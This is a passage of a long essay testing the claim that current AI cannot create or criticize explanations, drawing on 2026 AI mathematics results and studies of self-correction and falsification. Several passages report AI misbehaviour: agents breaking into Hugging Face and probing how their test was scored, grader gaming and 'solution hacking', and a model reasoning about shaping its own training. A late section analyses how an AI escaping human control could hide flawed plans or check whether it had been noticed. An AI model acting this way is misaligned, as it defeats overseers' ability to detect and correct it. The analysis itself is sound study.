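In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved nearly all of its best-known problems by finding counterexamples. A counterexample is one object that breaks a general rule, so a machine can find one by trying many candidates. Until the autumn, a fallibilist could therefore have attributed most of the famous successes to fast searching. Gowers also pointed out that models could prove difficult statements, and he expected his observations to become outdated quickly. Two months later, only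 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which nobody can get by checking cases one at a time.

The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √x. For example, there are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most a few hundred million. One of OpenAI's October results had given a limit of roughly x^(7/8), which is 100 trillion for the same x.

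Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter by Alpöge about how he and Claude found the proof. Alpöge chose the approach. He had seen two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar full-scale one. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

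He gives one example. Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in a setting built from polynomials. His argument uses the fact that a polynomial can have the same zero several times over, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude hoped to imitate this by repeatedly applying a known operation, the theta lift. Claude suggested a chain of √X steps for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

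As Alpöge describes it, the suggestion was a conjecture in Popper's sense, because it was a guess at the solution to a definite problem and could have failed. He adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" Once he had seen the answer, no other length seemed to fit, which is close to what Deutsch means by "hard to vary."

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that many people wrongly think the AI proved the hypothesis alone. He argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That seems right about the Riemann hypothesis, but the objection is much weaker against the October results, most of which involved no guidance beyond the first prompt.

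### Inventing a construction or a method

One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing slightly better than the standard approximate methods is about as hard as finding an exact solution. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes the messages she sent him that evening. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing something out with so much redundancy that one can test it by looking at only a few symbols. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness", different from the long code and the short code that researchers already had.

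Her opinion carries weight because she knew the earlier work and was one of the people most likely to notice if the model had only combined pieces of it. But she was writing within hours of the release and found the paper almost unreadable, so pieces of earlier work may still turn up in it.

In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song used AI to solve another old problem, which is like finding the cheapest way to join fifty towns by cable when you know the price of every possible link. A method from 1995 runs in time proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. The new method achieves the same speed without them. Aaronson's later post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They describe their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. Researchers rarely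 give away credit for a paper's main ideas, so this is unusually good evidence that the ideas came from AI.

AI has helped break some records without any new method. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) describes AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank, where rank measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are. Between August and November the searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is closer to Gauss's use of known laws to calculate the orbit of Ceres than to Kepler's discovery of new laws of planetary motion.

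Recombining existing methods sometimes produced surprisingly strong results. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page October paper that gave the x^(7/8) limit describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote a mathematician who says nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The closest case to a contest with human defenders comes from cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model working with one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, that would cut the number of guesses an attacker needs from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about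 2 × 10¹⁹. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had put it to use. The model beat a defence that inventive people had built and others like them had examined, but nobody was changing that defence while the model worked.

We can learn less about explanation from OpenAI's protein designs, because laboratory tests could show which of the new proteins worked without anyone knowing why. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes using general-purpose models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and OpenAI says 11% of the designs bound overall (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026).

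### Does a proof explain anything?

A fallibilist can similarly say that some mathematical proofs show *that* a statement is true without showing why. For example, the first four odd numbers add up to a square: 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4². Routine algebra can prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², but it doesn't make the result seem obvious. Another proof does, by starting with a single tile and adding L-shaped borders of 3, 5, 7 and so on, each of which turns a square into the next larger square.

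The AI proofs of 2026 looked more like the algebra, at least at first. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of it. Marcus objects that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill 250,000 pages and that nobody has yet learned general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had expected any proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

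Length is a poor guide to this, however. Somebody posted a 76,000-line version five days after the original, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that version too. A badly written paper can also contain a good explanation. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of what the strange new code achieved, she asked another OpenAI model, Astra, which gave her a reasonable one by combining claims from all over the paper, so at least part of the explanation was already there.

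### A random sample of open questions

To avoid the bias of looking only at famous successes, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers. The models worked in order from weakest to strongest. Each later model tried the conjectures that were still unresolved and could read the earlier attempts. The median attempt cost less than two dollars. Together the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Fresh copies of the same models reviewed these and accepted 84% of them.

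The reviewing models also rated how new each counterexample was. In the first two rounds, they rated about 60% as objects any specialist would have thought to try, and the rest as standard variations. The strongest model produced only six counterexamples in the third round, and the reviewer rated five of them as non-obvious combinations of known ingredients. It put none of the counterexamples in its top category, which was for objects that can't be reduced to known ingredients.

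Another sign of originality is whether a solution introduces new concepts. Euler's method, for instance, depends on sorting pieces of land by whether they have an odd or even number of bridges. Of the 410 responses that Jenne and colleagues collected, 340 introduced no new definitions.

The typical solution in this sample therefore used known ideas competently, and the code in the Unique Games proof looks like an exception. Most human mathematics is probably similar. As Boden says, even the most creative people spend most of their time exploring within rules they already have. The models didn't usually invent new concepts, perhaps because ordinary open questions don't usually need them.

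### Posing conjectures that nobody asked for

A machine can easily produce a statement that nobody has written down before. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes HypothesiX, a system that looks for new conjectures, and several earlier systems. It also gives three criteria for a discovery by AI: the AI should make the discovery without human help, the discovery should uncover a concrete mathematical structure, and it should matter enough to start new research. According to the paper, however, people often still have to judge how new and important a generated conjecture is.

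*LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) aims to find conjectures as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Its system scores each candidate for how fundamental, new and significant it seems, then uses Lean to check that the statement is well formed, new and not trivial. A statement can pass all the Lean checks and still be worthless. For example, a claim about the last digit of the millionth prime whose digits add up to 31 is well formed, new and not obvious, but nobody would care whether it was true.

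In the sample of 200, models produced a more promising kind of conjecture almost by accident. They sometimes refuted a conjecture with a trivial counterexample, such as a network consisting of a single dot, that its authors had probably never meant to include. They often then listed changes to the conjecture that would rule the counterexample out, which follows Popper's scheme. The new guesses were modest, though, and Jenne and colleagues suspect that some only restored what the human authors had originally meant.

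In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research proposals by 49 researchers in language processing with proposals a language model wrote on the same topics. Another 79 researchers rated the proposals without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's proposals averaged about 5.6 and the human ones about 4.8. But only about 200 of the roughly 4,000 ideas the model produced for each topic were distinct.

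*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same team a year later, tested the ideas by having people carry them out. Each of 43 researchers spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper. When other experts reviewed the results blind, scores for the model's ideas had fallen significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do now. But it shows that an idea can impress experts as novel and still turn out to be worse than it looked, which is a reason to distrust any study that stops at the proposal.

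*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) argues that a model can't avoid producing bad ideas along with good ones. An earlier theory of why models state falsehoods, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, implied that discovery was practically impossible, because almost everything a model hasn't read is false. The paper adds a small frontier of plausible conjectures, where truths are less rare, and derives a limit on how much a model can discover there relative to the falsehoods it produces. If one frontier statement in twenty is true and a model can't tell which, it will produce about nineteen falsehoods for each discovery. This fits Popper's account of discovery, which relies on criticism to remove bad guesses.

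*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) points out that laboratory experiments have confirmed predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, an AI research system. These results are encouraging for AI, but people selected which predictions to test, so the successes don't show how good the untested predictions were.

### Can a model jump?

In *LLMs Can't Jump*, Zahavy argues that language models have become very good at generalizing from data and are getting good at deduction, but can't jump from experience to the basic principles of a theory. Einstein included this jump in a diagram of scientific discovery he drew for his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952. He thought people had to jump because no logical path led from experience to the principles. According to *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy thinks Einstein made the jump to general relativity by imagining what someone in a falling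 lift would feel, and that a model without a body can't do this. Einstein may have done it this way, but that doesn't show that nobody could have got there by another route.

A fallibilist will like Zahavy's conclusion but should be uneasy about the argument. Popper thought that nobody learns by generalizing from data, so he could not have agreed that models have mastered it. If he was right, a model that solves a new problem must have made a guess at some point.

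*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* gives a second example. Classical physics implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy. Deduction from the theory's premises had produced this absurd result, so more deduction from them could not remove it. Max Planck had to propose a possibility that the old theory didn't contain. The AI proofs of 2026 don't show that a model could do this, since every step in them follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Finding those steps may take a great deal of imagination, but it doesn't require proposing a new law of nature. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that mathematics still has to account for where new rules come from, and that generalizing, deducing and jumping can't do so by themselves.

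*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether a model would give up its usual way of completing a pattern when the stated constraints ruled it out. Several models did so and found a correct alternative. The experiment measured only part of a jump, because the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Planck had to work out for himself which part of physics to give up.

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. If a model trained on nothing written after 1904 came up with relativity, it would be hard to deny that it could jump. A failure would be less informative, because the model would have far less to learn from than today's models do, and nearly all the physicists alive in 1904 failed too. Open problems in mathematics already provide a version of this test, because a model can't have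 copied a solution that nobody has written yet. Models have now solved many such problems. Physics and biology have nothing comparable so far, because nobody can check a new theory of gravity as quickly and surely as Lean checks a proof.

### Choosing what to work on

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, say that a model can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help. They think people should concentrate on judgement and vision instead. This assumes that models are worse at deciding which results are worth having. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, examined how much of that skill a machine could learn.

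Gangloff used Mathlib, a large library of theorems in Lean. Mathematicians single out some of these theorems by marking them as a file's main results, putting them on lists of important theorems, or giving them names such as "Fermat's little theorem". Gangloff described each theorem by simple features, including the length of its statement and proof and how many areas of mathematics the proof draws on. He then measured how often a weighted score of these features ranked a theorem that people had singled out above one they had not, which would happen half the time by chance.

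| What ranks the theorems | Marked as main results | On lists | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| A language model shown only the statement | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both together | 81% | 87% | 84% |

He also asked whether these groups of mathematicians have the same taste. If A is the accuracy of a score fitted to one group and A₀ is the accuracy of a score fitted to all of them together, then the share of the group's taste that is common to everyone is

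(A₀ − ½) / (A − ½)

For theorems marked as main results, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. For the other two groups, it is 99% and 98%. Mathematical taste is apparently not mysterious or very personal, and a machine can learn much of it.

That still isn't enough to choose a new problem. Gangloff's scores only rank theorems that people had already judged worth including in Mathlib. Deep proofs that draw on several areas also score higher. Euler's proof about the bridges was short and used almost no earlier mathematics, so a machine that chose by these scores might have discarded it, though it helped start a new branch of mathematics. Gangloff says that AI has so far contributed within a fairly fixed framework and in pursuit of a fixed objective, and that models do not yet choose their own questions and definitions as mathematicians do.

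That could change soon. theHigherGeometer (2026), on the social network Mathstodon, quotes an October essay which predicts that AI companies will claim their newest models have "research taste". As evidence, the companies would show that a model given one problem from a mathematician's area can find and solve all the related problems in that person's research programme. This would be impressive, but a person would still have chosen the first problem.

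In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the mathematician Mark Braverman complains that people who ask what will happen to mathematics are treating themselves as spectators. He would rather they asked what they *want* to happen. If what counts as interesting mathematics is partly a decision, a machine can't simply discover the right problem to work on. Like Euler, it can only pick one and see whether anybody else cares.

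### Can anyone test Deutsch's criterion?

Deutsch thinks that choosing problems matters most. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed the quantum-gravity test that Deutsch said would convince him, in which a model must also explain why it chose the problem. The Decoder quotes Deutsch's answer to how we know that people are general intelligences: "By telling their story." He said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not mechanically turning them into actions.

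However, a language model can write a moving account of why it came to love quantum gravity whether or not that happened. People's stories aren't very reliable either. Kekulé said he found the benzene ring after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but he first told this story in public in 1890, 25 years after he published the ring.

Researchers could check a model's account of its work against records of what it did. They could give a model plenty of computing time and no assignment, and look at which problems it took up, what it tried and what it abandoned. If it chose an important problem that nobody had suggested, worked on it for months and solved it, researchers could see this in the records. Neither of the great results of autumn 2026 would meet this standard, because people supplied the 4,000 problems behind the October release and Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis.

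One clear success in such a test would refute the claim that a particular model can't create explanations. A failure wouldn't prove that claim, because a capable model might have chosen badly or been unlucky. By Popper's standard, then, the fallibilists' premise about current AI is the falsifiable one, and they should say which results short of quantum gravity would change their minds.

Models already show small signs of setting themselves problems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July spent much of their effort trying to work out how their test was scored, a question nobody had assigned to them. They did so to do better at a task that people had given them, so they chose only the means. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that a model sometimes reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training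 would shape later models, though it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Neither case amounts to choosing motivations in Deutsch's sense, but both show that a model can ask some questions without being told to.

### What is left of the premise

AI systems have clearly proved conjectures that people stated and invented constructions and methods, sometimes with no human help after the first prompt. They can also pose new conjectures, but whether they can pose important ones is in dispute. Nobody has yet shown a model choosing a major research problem on its own and solving it.

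The Unique Games proof is a problem for fallibilists whether or not it took explanatory creativity. They might say it took none, because mathematics, like chess, has fixed rules and a checker can score every attempt. But then a machine without explanatory creativity has beaten specialists at a problem they had worked on for more than twenty years. The same could happen wherever a machine can test its own attempts, including in computer security, as HAWK's designers found out. If fallibilists say instead that the proof took some explanatory creativity, then present AI has some, and the premise that it has none is false.

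The first answer is easier to defend, and it still leaves the fallibilist an argument. In every success described here, somebody had told the model what the problem was, or the problem arose from a task it already had. In a long contest, nobody would tell the model which problem to solve. The Hugging Face agent that blamed an overloaded server may have been able to solve that problem, but it had misidentified what was wrong, and none of the 2026 proofs shows that a model would have noticed the mistake.

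## Can current models criticize their own hypotheses?

The Hugging Face agent that blamed an overloaded server needed some way to find out that it was wrong. In Popper's scheme, errors are found through criticism. Criticism matters at least as much as conjecture, because guesses are easy to make and knowledge grows only when somebody discovers which ones are mistaken.

Suppose that one guess in twenty is right, and that a critic rejects 90% of the wrong guesses and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 guesses, 45 right ones and 95 wrong ones survive, so about a third of the survivors are right. A second critic that is equally accurate but makes errors independently of the first leaves about 40 right guesses and 10 wrong ones. The two rounds of criticism raise the share of right guesses from 5% to about 80% without any improvement in the guessing. If the second critic makes the same errors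 as the first, the share stays at about a third after the second round.

It therefore matters where the criticism comes from. Someone who has added up a restaurant bill can check it with a calculator, ask a friend to check it, or add it up again. The person's bad habits in arithmetic don't affect the calculator, but the friend may share a few of them, and the person still has them all when adding again. An AI might likewise check its work with a proof checker, test suite or experiment, ask another model to check it, or reread it with no new information.

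### Looking again without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer questions, review their answers for mistakes and then answer again. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the weaker GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

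Huang and colleagues found that some earlier experiments reporting large gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question had only five options, and replacing each wrong first answer with up to two random guesses from the remaining four would have reached about 88%. Nearly all the improvement could therefore have come from the answer key. Another published gain disappeared when the first prompt included instructions that had originally appeared only in the review prompt.

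Debate between copies of one model didn't help much either. Three copies that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers in all, got 83% of the arithmetic problems right, while taking the most common of nine separately generated answers got 88.2%. Voting is also limited because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of three answers would have been right at least 86% of the time, but it was right 82.5% of the time.

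These models are now obsolete. Today's reasoning models often change course in their working before they answer, so some self-criticism takes place before anyone sees a result. But criticism requires acting on a fault as well as noticing it. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), fourteen models judged whether programs contained particular kinds of error, and about 17% of nearly 7,000 judgements were wrong. In 27% of the cases where a model missed a bug, it had correctly described how the bug would arise and then explained it away. Another model classified these cases, so the 27% is approximate.

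Thomas has a different complaint, that models learn from their errors only during training. Later mistakes typically don't change the strengths of their internal connections, so a model that corrects a mistake in one conversation may repeat it in another. Agents can partly work around this by keeping notes, but a note helps only if the model recognized the mistake.

### Finding the case that breaks a program

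Criticism is easier to test in programming, because a computer can check whether an objection is correct. For example, a program might look for the largest number in a list by starting with 0 and replacing it whenever it meets a larger number. This works on most lists people would think to try, but the list −5, −3, −8 shows that the program is wrong, because it answers 0 instead of −3.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked five models to find an input that would make each program fail. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded for fewer than 9% of the programs, although it could solve an estimated 48% of the same problems, based on its contest rating. Letting models run code or showing them a correct solution made little difference. The researchers concluded that refuting a subtly wrong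 answer can be harder for a model than finding a right one.

The score is low partly because of how they selected the programs. They threw out any that a random test generator could break within a minute, and they favoured those that had passed all the organizers' tests, though human contestants had later broken even these.

A year later the results were much better. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studies a faulty program, runs small experiments on it and then writes inputs designed to break it. Using the model DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 64.8% of the programs, compared with 23.8% when the model's reasoning was switched off. The rise from 9% to 65% exaggerates the progress, because the programs came from a different collection that had not been filtered in the same way. The comparison with and without reasoning is fairer, and it suggests that reasoning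 makes a model a much better critic. Training helps too. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that a model trained to find counterexamples to formal mathematical statements substantially outperformed the best existing models.

CodeHacker also criticizes its own evaluator. Before attacking a program, it tries to fool the tool that decides which inputs are legal, using illegal inputs that look acceptable and legal ones that look odd, and repairs the tool if it misclassifies any. It tests and repairs the tool that marks answers in the same way. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of problems. This weakens the fallibilist objection that a machine can't question the standard it judges by, though people still wrote the problem statement that served as the final standard.

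An outside checker can also miss many errors. In one widely used collection, the existing tests had accepted about 15% of the wrong programs that Shi and colleagues examined. Their additional tests cut this to about 4%.

### Do models look for evidence against their guesses?

In all these programming tests, the researchers had told the model that something was wrong. A scientist usually has to decide whether to look for a mistake. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule. They could propose other triples and hear whether each one fitted. A typical participant guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8-10-12, heard "yes" and grew more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 got it eventually.

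Testing examples that fit one's guess isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that the best test depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows this for three guesses that fit 2-4-6, when the true rule is "any three increasing numbers".

| Guess | How it relates to the rule | A test that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | Too narrow | 1-5-9, which breaks the guess but gets a "yes" |
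| Any three different numbers | Too broad | 9-5-1, which fits the guess but gets a "no" |
| Any three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Either 1-5-9 or 6-4-2 |

Somebody whose guess is too narrow can test fitting examples forever without hearing a "no".

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models similar puzzles with new rules and up to 45 turns. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that didn't. The models found between 6% and 73% of the rules, and those that tried harder to disprove their guesses generally did better. Jhaveri and colleagues then prompted the models to use two techniques that psychologists had used on people. One was to try the opposite of some property of the last triple, such as a descending triple after 8-10-12. These prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned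 before answering.

They also trained models on the behaviour that the "opposites" prompt had produced, and it carried over to other tasks. In a mathematics task, a model was told when its answer was wrong and got up to five more tries. A small model with the extra training eventually solved 60% of the problems from a difficult competition, compared with 33% without it, but a larger model gained little.

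Models have probably read about Wason's experiment, so Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, replaced the numbers with words. For example, a model might see the names of a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and have to work out that the rule is "animals", not "vertebrates". The best of twelve models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, while no model without reasoning solved more than 41%. Again, the models that looked for disconfirming examples tended to win. GPT-5.2-Chat seems to have lost partly because its conjectures were poor, since in nearly every game it lost, it had guessed at least once that the rule was about spelling, such as every name containing three vowels.

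For a fallibilist, these results don't prove that models lack the ability to criticize. Wason's participants made the same mistake, even though people can in principle explain anything, on Deutsch's view. A short instruction also improved the models considerably, so the bias looks more like a habit than a missing ability. But people wrote that instruction, and an AI acting alone would have to think of it or have learned it in training.

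### A procedure named after Popper

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER to test hypotheses against large collections of existing data. One hypothesis was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signal used by the immune system. POPPER goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes a measurable effect that the hypothesis would lead one to expect. For instance, ZAP70 might be more active in tissues where genes related to interleukin-2 are more active. The *null hypothesis* is that there is no such effect.
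2. A separate check, also by a language model, discards the test if it has too little to do with the main hypothesis.
3. An agent writes and runs code to analyse the data. It reports a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as striking if the null hypothesis were true.
4. The system converts the p-value into a measure of evidence called an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
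5. It stops when the running total is high enough or it has used up its allowance of tests.

The conversion in the fourth step uses the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

With κ = ½, a p-value of 1 gives e = 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 gives e = 5. Each e-value works like the payout from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse. If the null hypothesis is true, such bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £10 is at most one in ten, however many bets one makes and whenever one stops. A threshold of 10 so keeps the risk of a false positive to 10%. Ordinary p-values don't offer this protection. Someone who runs 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, and accepts any p-value below 0.05, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

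The first test of ZAP70 found nothing, which left the total at 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. A later test, on rare variants of the gene, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and raised the total above 10.

When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect, POPPER still reported an effect 8% to 10% of the time. It detected about 60% of the real effects. Nine specialists did about as well on one set of hypotheses but took nearly ten times as long.

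Removing the relevance check raised false positives on the biological data from about 8% to 30% or more. So a second model can be a useful critic, at least when it has a definite question to answer, which the debating copies of GPT-3.5 lacked. But the formula couldn't make up for a bad critic. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, ran the whole system, the false-positive rate on one biological dataset was 78%.

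The system tries to reject the null hypothesis and, if it succeeds, counts the researcher's hypothesis as validated. Popper would probably have objected to the use of his name, because no result can refute the researcher's hypothesis. Even the worst result only halves the running total of evidence for it. A stricter test would look for a result that the hypothesis rules out. Rejecting the idea that ZAP70 has no effect also doesn't explain how the gene works.

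### Satisfying the grader

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that models tested on scientific reasoning reached correct answers by invalid shortcuts that avoided the reasoning the questions were supposed to test. It calls this "solution hacking". Similarly, a child who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and a teacher who looks only at the answer will give full marks. When the researchers took steps to block the shortcuts, the scores of leading models fell by varying amounts.

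When a test suite supplies the reward in training, a program that exploits a gap in the tests gets the same reward as one that works. The model can therefore learn to make the tests pass instead of making the program work. In Popper's terms, an easier problem has then replaced the original one, and the model has no incentive to criticize the change.

However, finding a gap in a grader takes some critical skill. The agents in July's cybersecurity test put a lot of effort into learning how the scoring worked. A model that games its grader may be good at finding faults in a standard but leave faults in its own work, because it isn't rewarded for finding those.

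### When nothing can check the answer

Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes updated results that METR published in November, in which models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Over the same period, METR found that some of AI's abilities were still improving exponentially.

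Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap, because it is harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success. In *Grant Sanderson* (2026), an interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, Patel points out that a benchmark and a training environment are basically the same thing. Without an automatic way to score conjectures, it is hard to train a model to make good ones.

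Some ideas take so long to prove useful that even people can't score them at the time. Patel suggests that it might have taken a hundred years to check whether group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, was a useful concept. Sanderson agrees and describes how Joseph-Louis Lagrange, in about 1770, studied why formulas exist for solving equations up to the fourth degree. Lagrange noticed that it helped to ask how many values an expression can take when its letters change places. For example, the four letters in ab + cd have 24 arrangements, but the expression takes only three different values. This can turn a fourth-degree equation into a third-degree one. Lagrange couldn't make the method work for the fifth degree, so a grader that rewarded only solved problems would have given him no credit.

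Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula exists for equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then saw the need to study the symmetries themselves, but the mathematicians who reviewed his papers rejected them, and he died in 1832, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published the papers in 1846. Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory in about 1870, and in the 1960s they helped physicists predict quarks.

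The human reviewers in this history were wrong too, so it doesn't show that machines are at a special disadvantage. But Lagrange, Galois and Liouville each judged that an idea was promising long before anyone could confirm it, and nobody knows how to turn that judgement into a score. Sanderson suggests rewarding simple concepts that achieve a lot, which is similar to Deutsch's preference for explanations that are hard to vary. Patel expects AI to make such judgements eventually, because people somehow do.

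### Mistakes that people can see

Popper argued that criticism lets us discard a bad theory before we are harmed by acting on it. An AI trying to escape human control could likewise discard a bad plan before anyone saw it, if it could find the flaw itself. An AI that criticizes its own plans badly has to find the flaws by trying them. Its failures then give people evidence of what it is doing and more chances to notice an escape early.

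Many practical aims provide clear feedback, though, such as whether a program runs, a payment arrives or a password works. An AI doesn't need Galois's judgement to learn from these results. It can make up for poor self-criticism by trying many things, especially if it can practise where nobody is watching.

The feedback is much worse when the question is what other people know. Suppose an AI guesses that nobody has noticed it, carries on as before and sees no reaction. That is what it would see if the guess were right, but also if people were watching quietly while they prepared a response. Like 8-10-12 in Wason's experiment, the test can't show that the guess is wrong. To learn more, the AI might have to do something conspicuous, and its opponents could still choose not to react. A fallibilist has a good case here, because an AI that is poor at criticizing its own guesses depends on feedback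 that people can withhold.

They first have to notice the mistakes that are already visible and act on them, which OpenAI failed to do before the July attack.

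## Would an AI that creates explanations be dangerous?

An AI that could create explanations and criticize them well would meet the condition in the necessity claim. Most fallibilists think such an AI would be a person, and about as dangerous as other people. Adams (2026) interviewed Deutsch in February on *What The Bot with Reuben Adams* about why Deutsch believes that AGIs, which he defines as universal explainers, will pose no greater risk than humans.

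Four of Deutsch's ideas suggest that an AI that creates explanations would not be especially dangerous. He argues that people can think anything an AGI can. He also holds that a creative mind can't be an obedient one, so nobody could build a genius that serves one mad goal forever. He expects better explanations to bring better morals, and he thinks AGIs with rights and a decent upbringing would mostly want to join society rather than destroy it.

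### Equal minds at unequal speeds

The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch told Patel that this can't be right. Even if some idea needed special hardware, his argument from universal computation would still apply, because that hardware would be another computer, which people could build and connect to their brains.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that performing a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A kindergartner could learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols and, in principle, use them to carry out any computation without knowing what it was for. Deutsch can answer that the child may come to understand it after growing up, but that takes years, and an opponent might act sooner.

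Universality means only that two machines can reach the same answer, and one may be far slower. A person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a computer needs about a billionth of a second. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a reply to critical rationalists, points out that running a program on hardware meant for something else can be extremely inefficient, and suggests that this happens when a brain multiplies.

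Deutsch agrees that faster hardware would mean faster progress, at least in some fields. On Strange Loop, a podcast by the AI company Sana, he said that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast will do ten times as much thinking, but an astronomer who needs three years of data from a satellite must still wait three years. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

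1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

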